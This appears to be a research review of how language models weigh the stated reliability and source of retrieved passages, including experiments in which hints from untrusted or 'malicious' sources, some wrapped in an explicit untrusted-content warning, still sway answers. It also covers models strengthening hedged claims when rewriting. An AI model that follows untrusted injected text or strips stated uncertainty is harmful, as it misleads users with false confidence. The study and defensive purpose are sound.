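# Why language models underuse the stated confidence and source of retrieved text

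## What a label on retrieved text should change in an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of writing. Their training stops at some date and covers many subjects thinly, so developers often use a program that fetches text from a search engine, a database or a stored memory and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. This method is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), and the fetched text is called a *retrieved passage*. Passages vary widely in quality, and many come with labels that help indicate it, such as a web address, a publisher's name, a reliability figure or a warning. Answers shift with these labels, but much less than the labels would justify. To call this a failure, we need an account of how far an answer should shift.

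Take a prompt with one question, one label and one passage:

> In which year did the branch line close to passengers? (A) 1952 (B) 1959 (C) 1964 (D) 1968
>
> Source note: This source is right 95% of the time on questions of this kind.
>
> Retrieved passage: The last passenger train left the terminus in the autumn of 1959.

If the label said 55% instead of 95% and every other word stayed the same, a careful human reader would form a different opinion about 1959. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used nearly this pair of labels in the experiments in *Same Answer, Different Future*, describing a source whose earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time.

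The model receives the question, label and passage as a single sequence of tokens. In an ordinary database program, a programmer could store a stated confidence of 95% in its own field and write code to weight the record by it. A language model has no separate field or explicit rule for this, so the label can affect how the model uses the passage only through computation learned in training, and that computation may use the passage without using the label. Tags and headings don't change this, since they are tokens too. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on retrieved text by wrapping a suggested answer in document tags, putting a sentence before it that called the excerpt untrusted, and sending everything as one user message.

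### Labels, prior answers and conflicts

A *provenance label* marks where a passage comes from (an address, a publisher, an author). A *confidence label* marks how likely the passage or its source is to be right, with a number, a hedge such as "unconfirmed", or a warning. A figure of 95% can be used directly in a calculation, but using a newspaper's name in one first requires a numerical estimate of the newspaper's reliability.

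The effect either label should have depends on what the model would have answered without the passage. This *prior answer* is a probability distribution over the options, and researchers have to estimate it. Guo and colleagues asked a model the same question up to 500 times without any hint and counted the replies. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) computed it from the scores the model gave to the possible answer tokens. Suppose the prior answer for the branch line is 60% for 1964, 20% for 1968, and 10% each for 1952 and 1959.

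The passage's answer, 1959, then disagrees with the model's prior answer, 1964. This is a *knowledge conflict*, a term that also covers disagreement between two passages. The taxonomy in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) has a further category for models that contradict themselves when a question is reworded, but that case involves no label. The model can give 1959 as its own answer, which is called *adoption*, or stay with 1964. It can also *abstain*, declining to answer because it lacks reliable information.

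The line between answering and abstaining is unclear in practice. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on unanswerable questions, count both "I don't know" and replies that express high uncertainty as abstention, so a heavily hedged answer can be graded either way. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, also includes refusals based on human values, which have little to do with the quality of a source.

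A label on retrieved text can change which answer the model gives and how firmly it states that answer. For example, lowering the stated confidence from 95% to 55% might change the answer from 1959 to 1964. Or the model might still answer 1959 but hedge it, as in "one source, which is often wrong, gives 1959". An experiment that records only which multiple-choice letter the model picks misses this second effect.

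Firmness also includes how much new evidence it takes to move a belief, which no single reply reveals. This is called *evidence weight*, and it is distinct from what the belief currently predicts. Li and colleagues point out that one head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both predict heads with probability one half, yet the next toss should move an estimate built on two tosses far more than one built on forty.

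### Reading a label, judging it and using it

A label can fail to affect the answer in several ways. The model may be unable to report the figure when asked, or may attach it to the wrong passage. It may report the figure correctly but misinterpret it, for instance by missing that 25% on a four-option question is no better than a random pick. Or it may report and interpret the label correctly when asked, yet give the same answer when the label changes. Asking the model about a source can reveal the first two failures. Detecting the third requires comparing its answers under different labels, because some models rank sources well but don't use the ranking when they answer.

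Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use a source's reliability when they answer. They asked a question with a numerical answer, recorded the model's estimate, attributed a different figure to a named news site, and asked again. They define *source discernment* as changing one's answer more for a more reliable source than for a less reliable one, and measure it as the rank correlation between the size of the change and an independent rating of the site. This criterion specifies the order of the updates but not their size, so it suits provenance labels, which carry no number.

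People also seem to want this. In a survey of 299 American users of language models by Ashkinaze and colleagues, most endorsed it. Anthropic asks for something close to it in its published account of how its Claude models should behave, which includes "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Neither the users nor the company quantified how much skepticism is appropriate.

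Using a label well is different from *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it holds with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Calibration concerns the model's confidence in its own knowledge, so a perfectly calibrated model could still ignore every label, and a badly calibrated one could shift by exactly the right amount from a bad starting point. Kumaran and colleagues addressed calibration before testing how a model used outside advice. They divided the raw scores of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by 3.3, which brought its confidence to within an average of 9 percentage points of its accuracy on questions about the latitudes of cities. Then they gave the model advice with a stated accuracy and compared its new confidence with that of an ideal observer.

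### The Bayesian benchmark

For a confidence label with a number in it, probability theory supplies the size of the shift. Guo and colleagues work it out for four options. Let $r$ be the stated probability that the source names the correct option, and suppose that when it errs it picks among the three wrong options with equal chance. The source names option X. If X is correct, the probability of that report was $r$. If some other option is correct, the source made one particular mistake out of three possible ones, and the probability was $(1-r)/3$. The likelihood ratio, which is how much better the report fits with X being correct than with X being wrong, is therefore

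$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of X by this ratio. (Odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.) With $p$ for the probability of X before the report and $p'$ for the probability after it, taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

The last term is the *Bayesian benchmark*, the log-odds shift that a stated reliability would justify if the model believed it. It is measured in log-odds because the shift then doesn't depend on the prior. In percentage points, the same evidence raises a 10% option by 19, a 50% option by 29 and a 90% option by 7, so anyone comparing percentages across questions would mistake these for three different effects.

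In the branch-line example, the prior probability of 1959 is 10%, or odds of about 0.11. The 55% label gives a likelihood ratio of 1.65/0.45, or about 3.7, which raises the odds to 0.41 and the probability to about 29%. The 95% label gives a ratio of 2.85/0.05, or 57, which raises the probability to about 86%.

| Stated reliability $r$ | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds shift | A 10% prior becomes | A 50% prior becomes |
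| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.85 | 2% | 14% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 55% | 3.7 | +1.30 | 29% | 79% |
| 75% | 9 | +2.20 | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 57 | +4.04 | 86% | 98% |

The shift is zero at 25%, because a source with that accuracy carries no information when there are four options. Below 25%, the shift is negative. A source that is right only 5% of the time does worse than chance, so if it names 1959, that is evidence against 1959.

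The options that the source did not name keep their proportions to one another. Under the 55% label, 1964 drops from 60% to 47% but is still the best answer, so a sensible model would answer 1964 with little confidence, or abstain. Under the 95% label, it would answer 1959. The best answer switches at $r$ = 2/3, where the two years are equally likely, and a different prior would move that point. A fixed rule such as "adopt anything above 80%" is therefore a bad policy even when every label is accurate. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, prove a general result of this sort, that no rule for deciding whether to consult a source can be optimal if it ignores the competence of whoever receives the advice.

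A 55% label could also be read as meaning that the model should end up 55% confident in 1959. The two readings agree when the prior is even across the four options, since a 25% prior combined with the ratio $3r/(1-r)$ gives back exactly $r$. They can give very different answers when the model already favors one option. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that its adviser had, for example, 70% accuracy on the dataset, and explained this as a 70% chance that the adviser's answer was correct. Their ideal observer treats the 70% as a likelihood and combines it with the prior. If the model starts out 80% sure of the opposite answer on a two-option question, this calculation gives the adviser's answer a 37% probability, whereas the explanation taken literally gives it 70%. A model that took the explanation literally would look far too easily persuaded by that standard. On either reading, 95%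 and 55% labels should produce very different answers.

### Limits of the benchmark

The benchmark applies only if the model believes the label, which is only more text and, in the experiments, is usually made up. Kumaran and colleagues invented their adviser. Guo and colleagues varied the stated accuracy but kept the suggested option fixed, so the source's real accuracy never changed. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), an audit that attaches various reliability figures to wrong suggestions, therefore uses the term "stated-reliability sensitivity" and makes no claim about the right level of trust.

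A model can reasonably doubt a label, and doubt makes its answer depend less on what the label says. Suppose a model gives the note on the source an even chance of being true, and otherwise assumes that the source picks at random. Then it should treat 95% as 60% and 55% as 40%, and the gap between the two shifts shrinks from 2.74 to 0.81. A weak response therefore shows an error only if it is weaker than any plausible level of doubt could explain, or goes in the wrong direction. Even the direction needs care, because a model that distrusts the label and assumes most sources are decent could reasonably move towards a source labelled 20%.

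The result also depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. With $K$ options, this assumption gives a ratio of $(K-1)r/(1-r)$, so on a yes-or-no question a 55% source is barely better than a coin flip and raises a 10% prior to 12%. On an open question with a hundred equally likely wrong answers, the same source raises the same prior to 93%, because it would be unlikely to give that particular answer by mistake. Real sources don't err evenly, so Kawada and Kellis describe a source by both its reliability and the distribution of its wrong answers. If 1959 is a popular misprint that every mistaken source repeats, the ratio on the four-option question falls to $r/(1-r)$, and the two labels lead to 12% and 68% instead of the benchmark's 29% and 86%.

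Sources that repeat each other cause a similar problem. Two independent 55% sources that both give 1959 would raise its probability from 10% to about 60%, but if one copied the other, the probability should be 29%, the same as with one source. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their beliefs when sources are independent and when they share a background. A retrieved page may likewise overlap with the model's own prior answer, because the model may have seen that page or its copies in training. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt describes the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset, which is some reason to expect shared mistakes, but their ideal observer does not account for this.

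Finally, a passage usually contains details beyond the answer that bear on its credibility, such as a quote from the closing timetable or a wrong county name. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, treat the source as evidence about whether to believe the message, and an implausible message as evidence about whether to trust the source. Other text in the prompt can also change how much a passage should be discounted. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) pairs a task description of stated reliability with worked examples, and its Bayesian reference moves away from the stated figure as the examples support or contradict the description.

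Ashkinaze and colleagues account for a claim's content with *truth discernment*, which means updating more when a claim would bring the estimate closer to the truth. They add a stricter rule that a model whose prior answer is correct should not update at all in response to a conflicting claim. Their survey respondents liked that rule as well, but it fits poorly with Bayesian updating. A model that is 60% sure of the right answer cannot verify that the answer is right, so a conflicting 95% source should shift its estimate.

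Comparing the same passage under two labels removes much of the difficulty about content. The timetable or the wrong county provides about the same evidence in both prompts, but with four options the answers still differ by 2.74 log-odds under the benchmark. The exception is a passage that lets the model check the claim itself, such as a short calculation, where neither label should matter much.

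## How far answers move with a stated reliability

Guo and colleagues kept the question and the suggested answer fixed, changed the description of the source, and measured the shift in log-odds. Most of their suggestions were single sentences without a surrounding passage, so little other text could have reduced the effect of the source description.

Guo and colleagues tested three small open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics. The models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, have 2 to 4 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer. For each model, the researchers picked 800 questions and one target option per question, whether or not it was correct, so that the model's prior probability for the target ranged evenly from 0 to 1. They then added "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", or the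 same text with "my friend" or "my dog" in place of the professor. They sampled 500 answers per question and condition from Qwen and Gemma, and 200 from SmolLM3.

### The constant shift

All three sources moved answers towards the target. The professor raised the target's log-odds by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog raised them by 2.40 in Qwen, which multiplies the odds by 11, and by 2.08 in Gemma. The friend had nearly the same effect as the dog. Under the Bayesian benchmark, the dog would have to be right 79% of the time to justify the shift in Qwen and 73% of the time to justify the shift in Gemma.

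The average shift hardly depended on how probable the target was beforehand. For prior probabilities between 10% and 90%, the fitted trend lines were close to flat, with a standard deviation below 0.23 log-odds for every model and source. The hint also left the other options in roughly the same proportions to one another. If $\pi(j)$ is the prior probability of option $j$, and the hint names option $i$, the new probabilities are approximately

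$$\hat{\pi}(j)\propto\begin{cases}\pi(j)\,e^{\Delta} & \text{if } j=i\\ \pi(j) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Statisticians call this an *exponential tilt*. In the branch-line example, Qwen's average dog shift would raise the probability of 1959 from 10% to 55% and halve the probabilities of the other three years, so 1964 would fall from 60% to 30%.

With a separate shift fitted for each question and source, the tilt removed 95% to 99% of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the hinted and unhinted distributions. Qwen slightly increased the differences between the remaining options, turning odds of 3 to 1 into about 3.5 to 1.

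The shift is also constant only on average. Under the dog hint, its standard deviation across questions was about 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma, part of which is sampling noise. Much of this variation comes from the question and the option, since questions where the dog hint moved the answer a lot were usually ones where the friend hint did too (the correlations were 0.86, 0.89 and 0.78 in the three models). Guo and colleagues therefore write the shift as $\Delta=\alpha_s+\eta(q,i)$, where $\alpha_s$ is the strength of the source and $\eta(q,i)$ is the susceptibility of the question and option. When they estimated the susceptibility from two sources and used it to predict the answers under the remaining one, the error was about a third or a quarter of the error with source strength alone.

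A Bayesian update has the same form when the source spreads its errors evenly, so these models update in roughly the right way. The remaining question is whether the size of the shift follows the source's reliability.

### Stated accuracy from 0% to 100%

To test this, Guo and colleagues replaced the professor and the dog with "an independent predictor". They told the models the predictor's answer, the probability that it was correct, and that when wrong it was equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. This rules out different assumptions about how the source makes mistakes. They tested nine accuracy figures on 200 questions per model, using only Qwen and Gemma.

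| Stated accuracy | Bayesian benchmark | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | +2.83 | +1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

When the stated reliability rises from 5% to 95%, the benchmark rises by 5.89 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the named option by 361. Qwen's shift rose by 1.46, a factor of 4.3, and Gemma's by 0.40, a factor of 1.5. On that log-odds scale, the label had about a quarter of its proper effect in Qwen and about a fifteenth in Gemma.

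Most of Qwen's error is at low stated reliabilities. At 95%, its shift almost equaled the benchmark. At 25%, where the prediction carries no information, it still moved by 2.70, and at 5%, where the prediction is evidence against the option, it moved nearly as far. A 0% label implies that the named option is wrong, yet under that label the option's average probability rose from 49% to 79% in Qwen and 73% in Gemma. Both models also moved further at 1% than at 5%. Gemma moved too far at low reliabilities and not far enough at high ones, much as if it applied a shift of about 1.7 to every source.

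The models can move away from an option when the wording rules it out directly. When the hint was "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)", the average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. The negated hint contains the same letter as the original, so the positive shifts can't come only from the letter appearing in the prompt. The models failed to infer from a low percentage that the named option is less likely.

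Words about the source also had more effect than numbers. Changing "my dog" to "a professor" added 1.46 to the shift in Qwen, as much as raising the stated reliability from 5% to 95%, and 1.34 in Gemma, over three times as much as the same increase in reliability. This comparison is rough because the question sets and the sentences differ. Crediting the suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" had an even larger effect, reducing the shift to 0.44 in both models.

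On average, the malicious hint still raised the odds of the named option by about half. This move towards the suggestion is unjustified, because a liar who knows the answer never names it and a liar who doesn't know it provides no information. The effect varied widely, and on many questions the models moved away from the suggestion. The vulnerable questions were partly predictable. Guo and colleagues selected about a fifth of the 425 questions on which the suggested answer was wrong, choosing those on which Qwen had moved most when the friend made the suggestion. On these, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random selection.

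### A retrieved passage with a warning

Guo and colleagues' last test comes closest to retrieval-augmented generation. They put the professor's or the dog's opinion inside a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer website, on 200 questions per model, nearly all with a wrong target. In one condition, they added a warning before the excerpt that it was untrusted and that the model should disregard both its answer and any instructions in it.

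| Model and source | Plain hint | Inside an excerpt | Excerpt with warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, professor | 3.68 | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen, dog | 2.23 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, professor | 3.03 | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma, dog | 1.91 | 3.18 | 1.63 |

The warning reduced the excerpt's effect by 1.0 to 2.0 log-odds, but the excerpt still multiplied the odds of the target by 2.7 to 7.8. If the warning had been fully effective, the excerpt would not have changed the odds. In Gemma, the dog's opinion had more influence when presented as retrieved text than when given in a plain sentence. Adding the warning to the retrieved text made it only slightly less influential than the plain sentence.

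### Disbelief, multiple choice and model size

A model might reasonably produce the numbers in the accuracy test because it doubts the label. Suppose it gives the stated accuracy a certain weight and otherwise assumes some default accuracy for the predictor. Qwen's shifts at 5% and 95% then imply a weight of about 16% and a default of about 95%. Gemma's imply a weight of 10% and a default of 66%. These values also reproduce the shifts at 25%, 50% and 75% to within 0.2, so doubt describes the middle of the data quite well.

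Doubt about the stated reliability is a weak justification for discounting it. Nothing in the prompt suggests that an unnamed predictor is right 95% of the time, and there is little reason to accept the prediction while discounting nearly all the information about the predictor. Doubt also doesn't explain why the 1% label moved answers more than the 5% label, or why the warning only partly worked.

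A more charitable explanation for the dog result is that someone who adds "my dog thinks the answer is (C)" to an exam question may be giving a hint. On one question, Gemma's written reasoning took the dog's suggestion as a sign of "a subtle mathematical context we are missing". This explanation fits suggestions from the malicious actor poorly. On some of those questions, the models' reasoning treated the suggestion as an instruction to choose that letter, which is an error in reading the prompt rather than in weighing evidence.

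Model size is harder to rule out. Guo and colleagues say that sampling hundreds of reasoned answers per question from much larger models would cost too much, and they leave open whether those models behave the same way. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* tested four larger models with a simpler measure. Each model answered 5,000 questions in five languages, then answered them again after a sentence attributing one wrong option to a source that was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often a model that first answered correctly switched to that wrong option.

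| Model | 20% source | 50% source | 90% source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma 4 31B responded strongly to the stated reliability, unlike its small relative in Guo and colleagues' test. Qwen3-32B didn't respond at all, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. The rates can't be converted into log-odds shifts, because the audit took one answer per prompt and didn't estimate how sure each model was at the start. A model that is nearly certain of a correct answer should keep it even against a 90% source, which might make GPT-5.4's flat row reasonable. Near-certainty can't explain Qwen3-32B's result, because it gave up more than a quarter of its correct answers whatever the stated reliability. In all four models, the sentence "A subject expert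 chose option X" caused more switching than the 90% source, which again suggests that a description in words is more effective than a percentage.

The audit turned extended reasoning off where it could, which may matter a lot. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* gave models a short list of numbers drawn around a hidden average, plus a sentence describing where that average was likely to be, and asked for the next number. When the sentence was precise and reliable, it was worth about 35 extra numbers on the list to an ideal Bayesian predictor. The experimenters then told the models that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, explained where the average would come from in that case, and made the sentence wrong 10% of the time. Its value to the ideal predictor fell to 5.0 extra numbers, nearly all of which came from checking the sentence against the list. With reasoning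 on, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got as much value from the sentence as the ideal predictor, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds as much. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 got the equivalent of about 1 extra number, not far above the 0.3 that a predictor can get without checking.

This is the best evidence against a general inability to use stated reliability. It also shows that the multiple-choice format isn't the cause, because the same large models fell far short on a numerical question when they answered without reasoning. But reasoning isn't enough, since Guo and colleagues' small models reasoned before every answer and still fell short. The task was also unusually favorable. Unlike with a retrieved passage about a branch line, the models had no prior knowledge of the hidden average, the prompt set out the complete statistical problem, and they could test the claim against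 the list.

The pattern is less clear in financial advice. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven current models what share of a household's savings should be in stocks. They used 800 households from an American survey that asked the same people about their willingness to take risks twice, two years apart. 41% of respondents changed their answer. From the survey, they calculated that a change in the answer should get about a third of the weight that a perfectly reliable answer would. When the prompt didn't mention reliability, five of the seven models gave the answer at least 96% of the weight they gave it when the prompt described it as very reliable. The two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, gave it 89% and 77%. Here too, the models seem to treat answers as close to highly reliable by default.

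A note saying that the client's stated risk attitude was unreliable, and that about 4 in 10 people change their answer, reduced the weight models gave it by very different amounts. The weight fell to between 37% and 46% of its previous level in Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7 and both Claude models, to between 64% and 71% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and only to 91% in GPT-6.1 Sol. A good adviser who discounts the stated attitude relies on what the client's age, income and wealth predict about it. Bakshi and colleagues found that the models, even those that cut the weight by about the right amount, mostly pulled everyone towards a middling portfolio, so that clients who refused all risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%.

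Current large models can therefore adjust their answers to a stated reliability much more than the small models Guo and colleagues tested, and a few adjust them by close to the right amount. The size of the adjustment depends on the model, whether it reasons before answering, and how fully the prompt describes the problem. None of these experiments repeats the full test, which compares answers with the Bayesian benchmark at stated accuracies from 0% to 100%, on a large model with reasoning on.

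### Whether a hedge survives

If a passage reports that the line "may have closed in 1959", an answer that gives 1959 as fact leaves out the uncertainty. Researchers have mostly studied this loss in rewriting and summarizing, where the standard is that the new text should be as certain as the original.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings to paraphrase or rewrite as newspaper copy, and 800 sentences from radiology reports to paraphrase or simplify for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each original or its new version expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which. The researchers compared its judgments with those of 129 people on 240 pairs. People agreed with one another only weakly, but the model matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

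Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings, depending on the model, and in 44% to 75% of the newspaper versions. It changed less often in radiology sentences, in 24% to 38% of those paraphrased and 13% to 27% of those simplified. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B were partial exceptions. Hedged sentences were affected most. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened between half and three quarters of the scientific findings that started out least certain. In one radiology example, the original sentence gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 8B stated it as the cause.

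Newspaper style probably accounts for some of this, since journalists also drop hedges. According to the same judge, certainty differed in 24% of human-written news versions of the findings, a much lower rate than any model's, although the human writers didn't have the same instructions. Larger models did better in some families but not others. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of newspaper versions, against 75% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.4 did no better overall than GPT-5.4 nano.

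Belem and colleagues also had the models summarize 500 academic abstracts, as someone might for a literature review. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match between abstract and summary, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. It changed less often than it did for single sentences, but the changes were much more one-sided. These figures are less reliable because the researchers haven't validated the matching step against human judgments.

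Summaries can also drop qualifications about scope. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) counts an overgeneralization whenever a summary contains a generalized conclusion and the original text doesn't, such as when a result about the study's participants becomes one about people in general. A measure of certainty can easily miss this change because both versions may be stated with equal certainty.

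Repeated rewriting can remove more of a text's stated uncertainty, which matters when one model's summary becomes a later model's retrieved passage. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first paraphrase. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning papers from before and after the spread of language models and found that hedging words in abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. That is consistent with models removing caution, but authors' habits could have changed for other reasons.

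Explicit instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, changes in certainty fell from 51% to 40% of scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% of newspaper versions. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the instructions removed most of the bias towards certainty but left many individual errors.

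A model might strengthen a hedged claim because it already has good evidence that the claim is true. In question answering, that could be correct, since a hedged source combined with a confident prior answer justifies a confident reply. Belem and colleagues tested this explanation by asking the models whether and how strongly they supported each scientific claim. Support for a claim was almost unrelated to whether its certainty rose or fell in the rewriting (a rank correlation of about −0.1), so prior knowledge doesn't seem to explain why the hedges disappear.

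## Models can rank sources without acting on the ranking

Few web pages include an estimate of their own accuracy. A search tool usually gives the model some text and its address, and the address can help only if the model associates it with a level of reliability and takes that into account when answering.

Google's AI Overviews feature uses a Gemini model to write an answer from a handful of search results. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) recounts that in 2024 the feature advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently because the model took joke posts on Reddit and satirical articles from The Onion at face value. The paper adds that OpenAI's deep research tool, which writes reports from many web pages, often confuses reliable information with jokes or rumors.

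Incidents like these can't show how much the labels mattered. Outsiders don't know whether the prompt named the site or whether the search returned anything better. Nobody tested the same joke with a more reputable site listed as its source, which would have isolated the label's effect. An audit that asks deployed chatbots about known falsehoods and counts how often they repeat them can measure how common such errors are, but it has the same limitations.

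### One bad source, or a bad source and a good one

Ahdritz and Kleiman built a controlled test of this problem, the Synthetic Media Literacy Test. They used GPT-4o to write documents in the style of seven sources: Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the amateur fiction site fanfiction.net, and a rambling, conspiratorial source with no attribution. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so the models had no prior answers to rely on. In one example, a Britannica-style entry gives a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

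Each document appeared in the prompt with its address, among unrelated web pages. The prompt's instructions were to evaluate the quality of the sources, discard the less trustworthy ones, and reply with only the answer or "I don't know".

In the single-source task, the only relevant document came from 4chan, fanfiction.net or the unattributed source, and the correct response was to abstain. In the two-source task, the model also received a reliable document with a slightly different number, and the correct response was to give the reliable number. Abstaining or giving both numbers counted as an error. In a third task, the model was asked to write a factual summary based on one reliable and one unreliable document, each containing a fact that the other lacked. Another model checked whether the summary included the unreliable document's fact.

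The table shows the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction. The last two columns are averages over the three reliable sources (Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia).

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Against a reliable source | In a summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 25% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 27% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 26% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 22% | 80% |
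| o3-mini | 98% | 5% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 4% | 38% |
| o3 | 100% | 5% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 11% | 14% |

Results were similar when the only document came from 4chan or was unattributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error rates, 37% and 47%, and every other model failed to abstain at least 83% of the time.

The first two columns show that o3 picked the fan fiction in at most 5% of cases when it had both documents, but repeated the fan fiction's number almost every time when that was the only relevant document. If o3 had given both documents equal weight, it would have picked the fan fiction about half the time, so its choices reflected some difference between them. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models recognize differences in source quality but still copy information from the prompt. They also report that all the models could correctly identify the better sources when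 asked.

A model can choose between two documents by giving one slightly more weight than the other, but to abstain when it has only one, it must give that document little weight in absolute terms. Suppose an agency's budget could be any of a hundred equally likely figures, and fan fiction gets it right 5% of the time. The story's figure is still the best single guess, but with only 5% confidence in it, the model should answer "I don't know". A model that treated fan fiction as 90% reliable and Britannica as 95% reliable would do well at choosing between them, but would fail every time to abstain when given only the fan fiction. Guo and colleagues' small models behaved much like this when given stated accuracies, moving a little further for better sources and much too far for bad ones.

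The error rates near 100% in the single-source test probably overstate how often these models would present fan fiction as fact in ordinary use. The models were told to discard "less trustworthy" sources, but they had no other relevant source to compare the document with. The required format also ruled out an answer such as "$9.5 billion, according to a short story", which would have been informative and honest.

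The summaries address both objections, because the models had a better source to compare with and could hedge or leave things out. Most models still used the fan fiction's fact in 35% to 80% of summaries. The two documents didn't contradict each other on that fact, so the models never had to choose between them. A small difference in weight again didn't keep the bad information out.

In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fully act on its own judgment of a source. Its written reasoning classed fan fiction as creative writing, to be used with caution and only if another source backed it up. No other source did, but the model then drafted a sentence saying that the agency might run grant programs, and the final summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the story. The only caution left was in the words "may" and "such as", so a reader couldn't tell that the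 program came from fiction.

### Reasoning, size and real news

Writing out reasoning before answering helped a lot in the two-source task. The three OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, had error rates of 8% or less for every pair of sources, apart from one o3 result of 28%. Error rates for models that didn't reason ranged from 7% to 48%. Reasoning lets a model state which source is better and then base its answer on that statement. It helped much less with a single source, where there was no contradiction to resolve. There, the OpenAI reasoning models were not meaningfully better than GPT-4o, and o3 put the fan fiction's fact in more summaries than GPT-4o did.

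Model size made little consistent difference. Against a reliable source, fan fiction misled Llama 3.3 70B 34% of the time and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 27% of the time. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 4B had nearly the same error rate with fan fiction, but with the unattributed source the larger model's error rate was 20% and the smaller model's was 34%.

The order of the documents also affected some models' accuracy, although it has no bearing on which source is more reliable. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate when the reliable document came first, and GPT-4o was usually more accurate when it came last. With Wikipedia and Reddit as the sources, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by roughly 22 percentage points between the two orders. Both models still made errors in their better order.

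A larger problem with the two-source results is that the documents differed in style as well as address. A model could have chosen an encyclopedia entry over a 4chan rant by style alone. Ahdritz and Kleiman reduced this difference with 413 pairs of real news articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. Each pair covered the same story, with one article from Reuters and the other from a site that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. They inserted a contradictory detail that no model could have seen before, such as the color of a politician's shirt, and gave the unreliable article's source as unknown.

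| Model | Error rate, synthetic pairs | Error rate, real news pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 24% |

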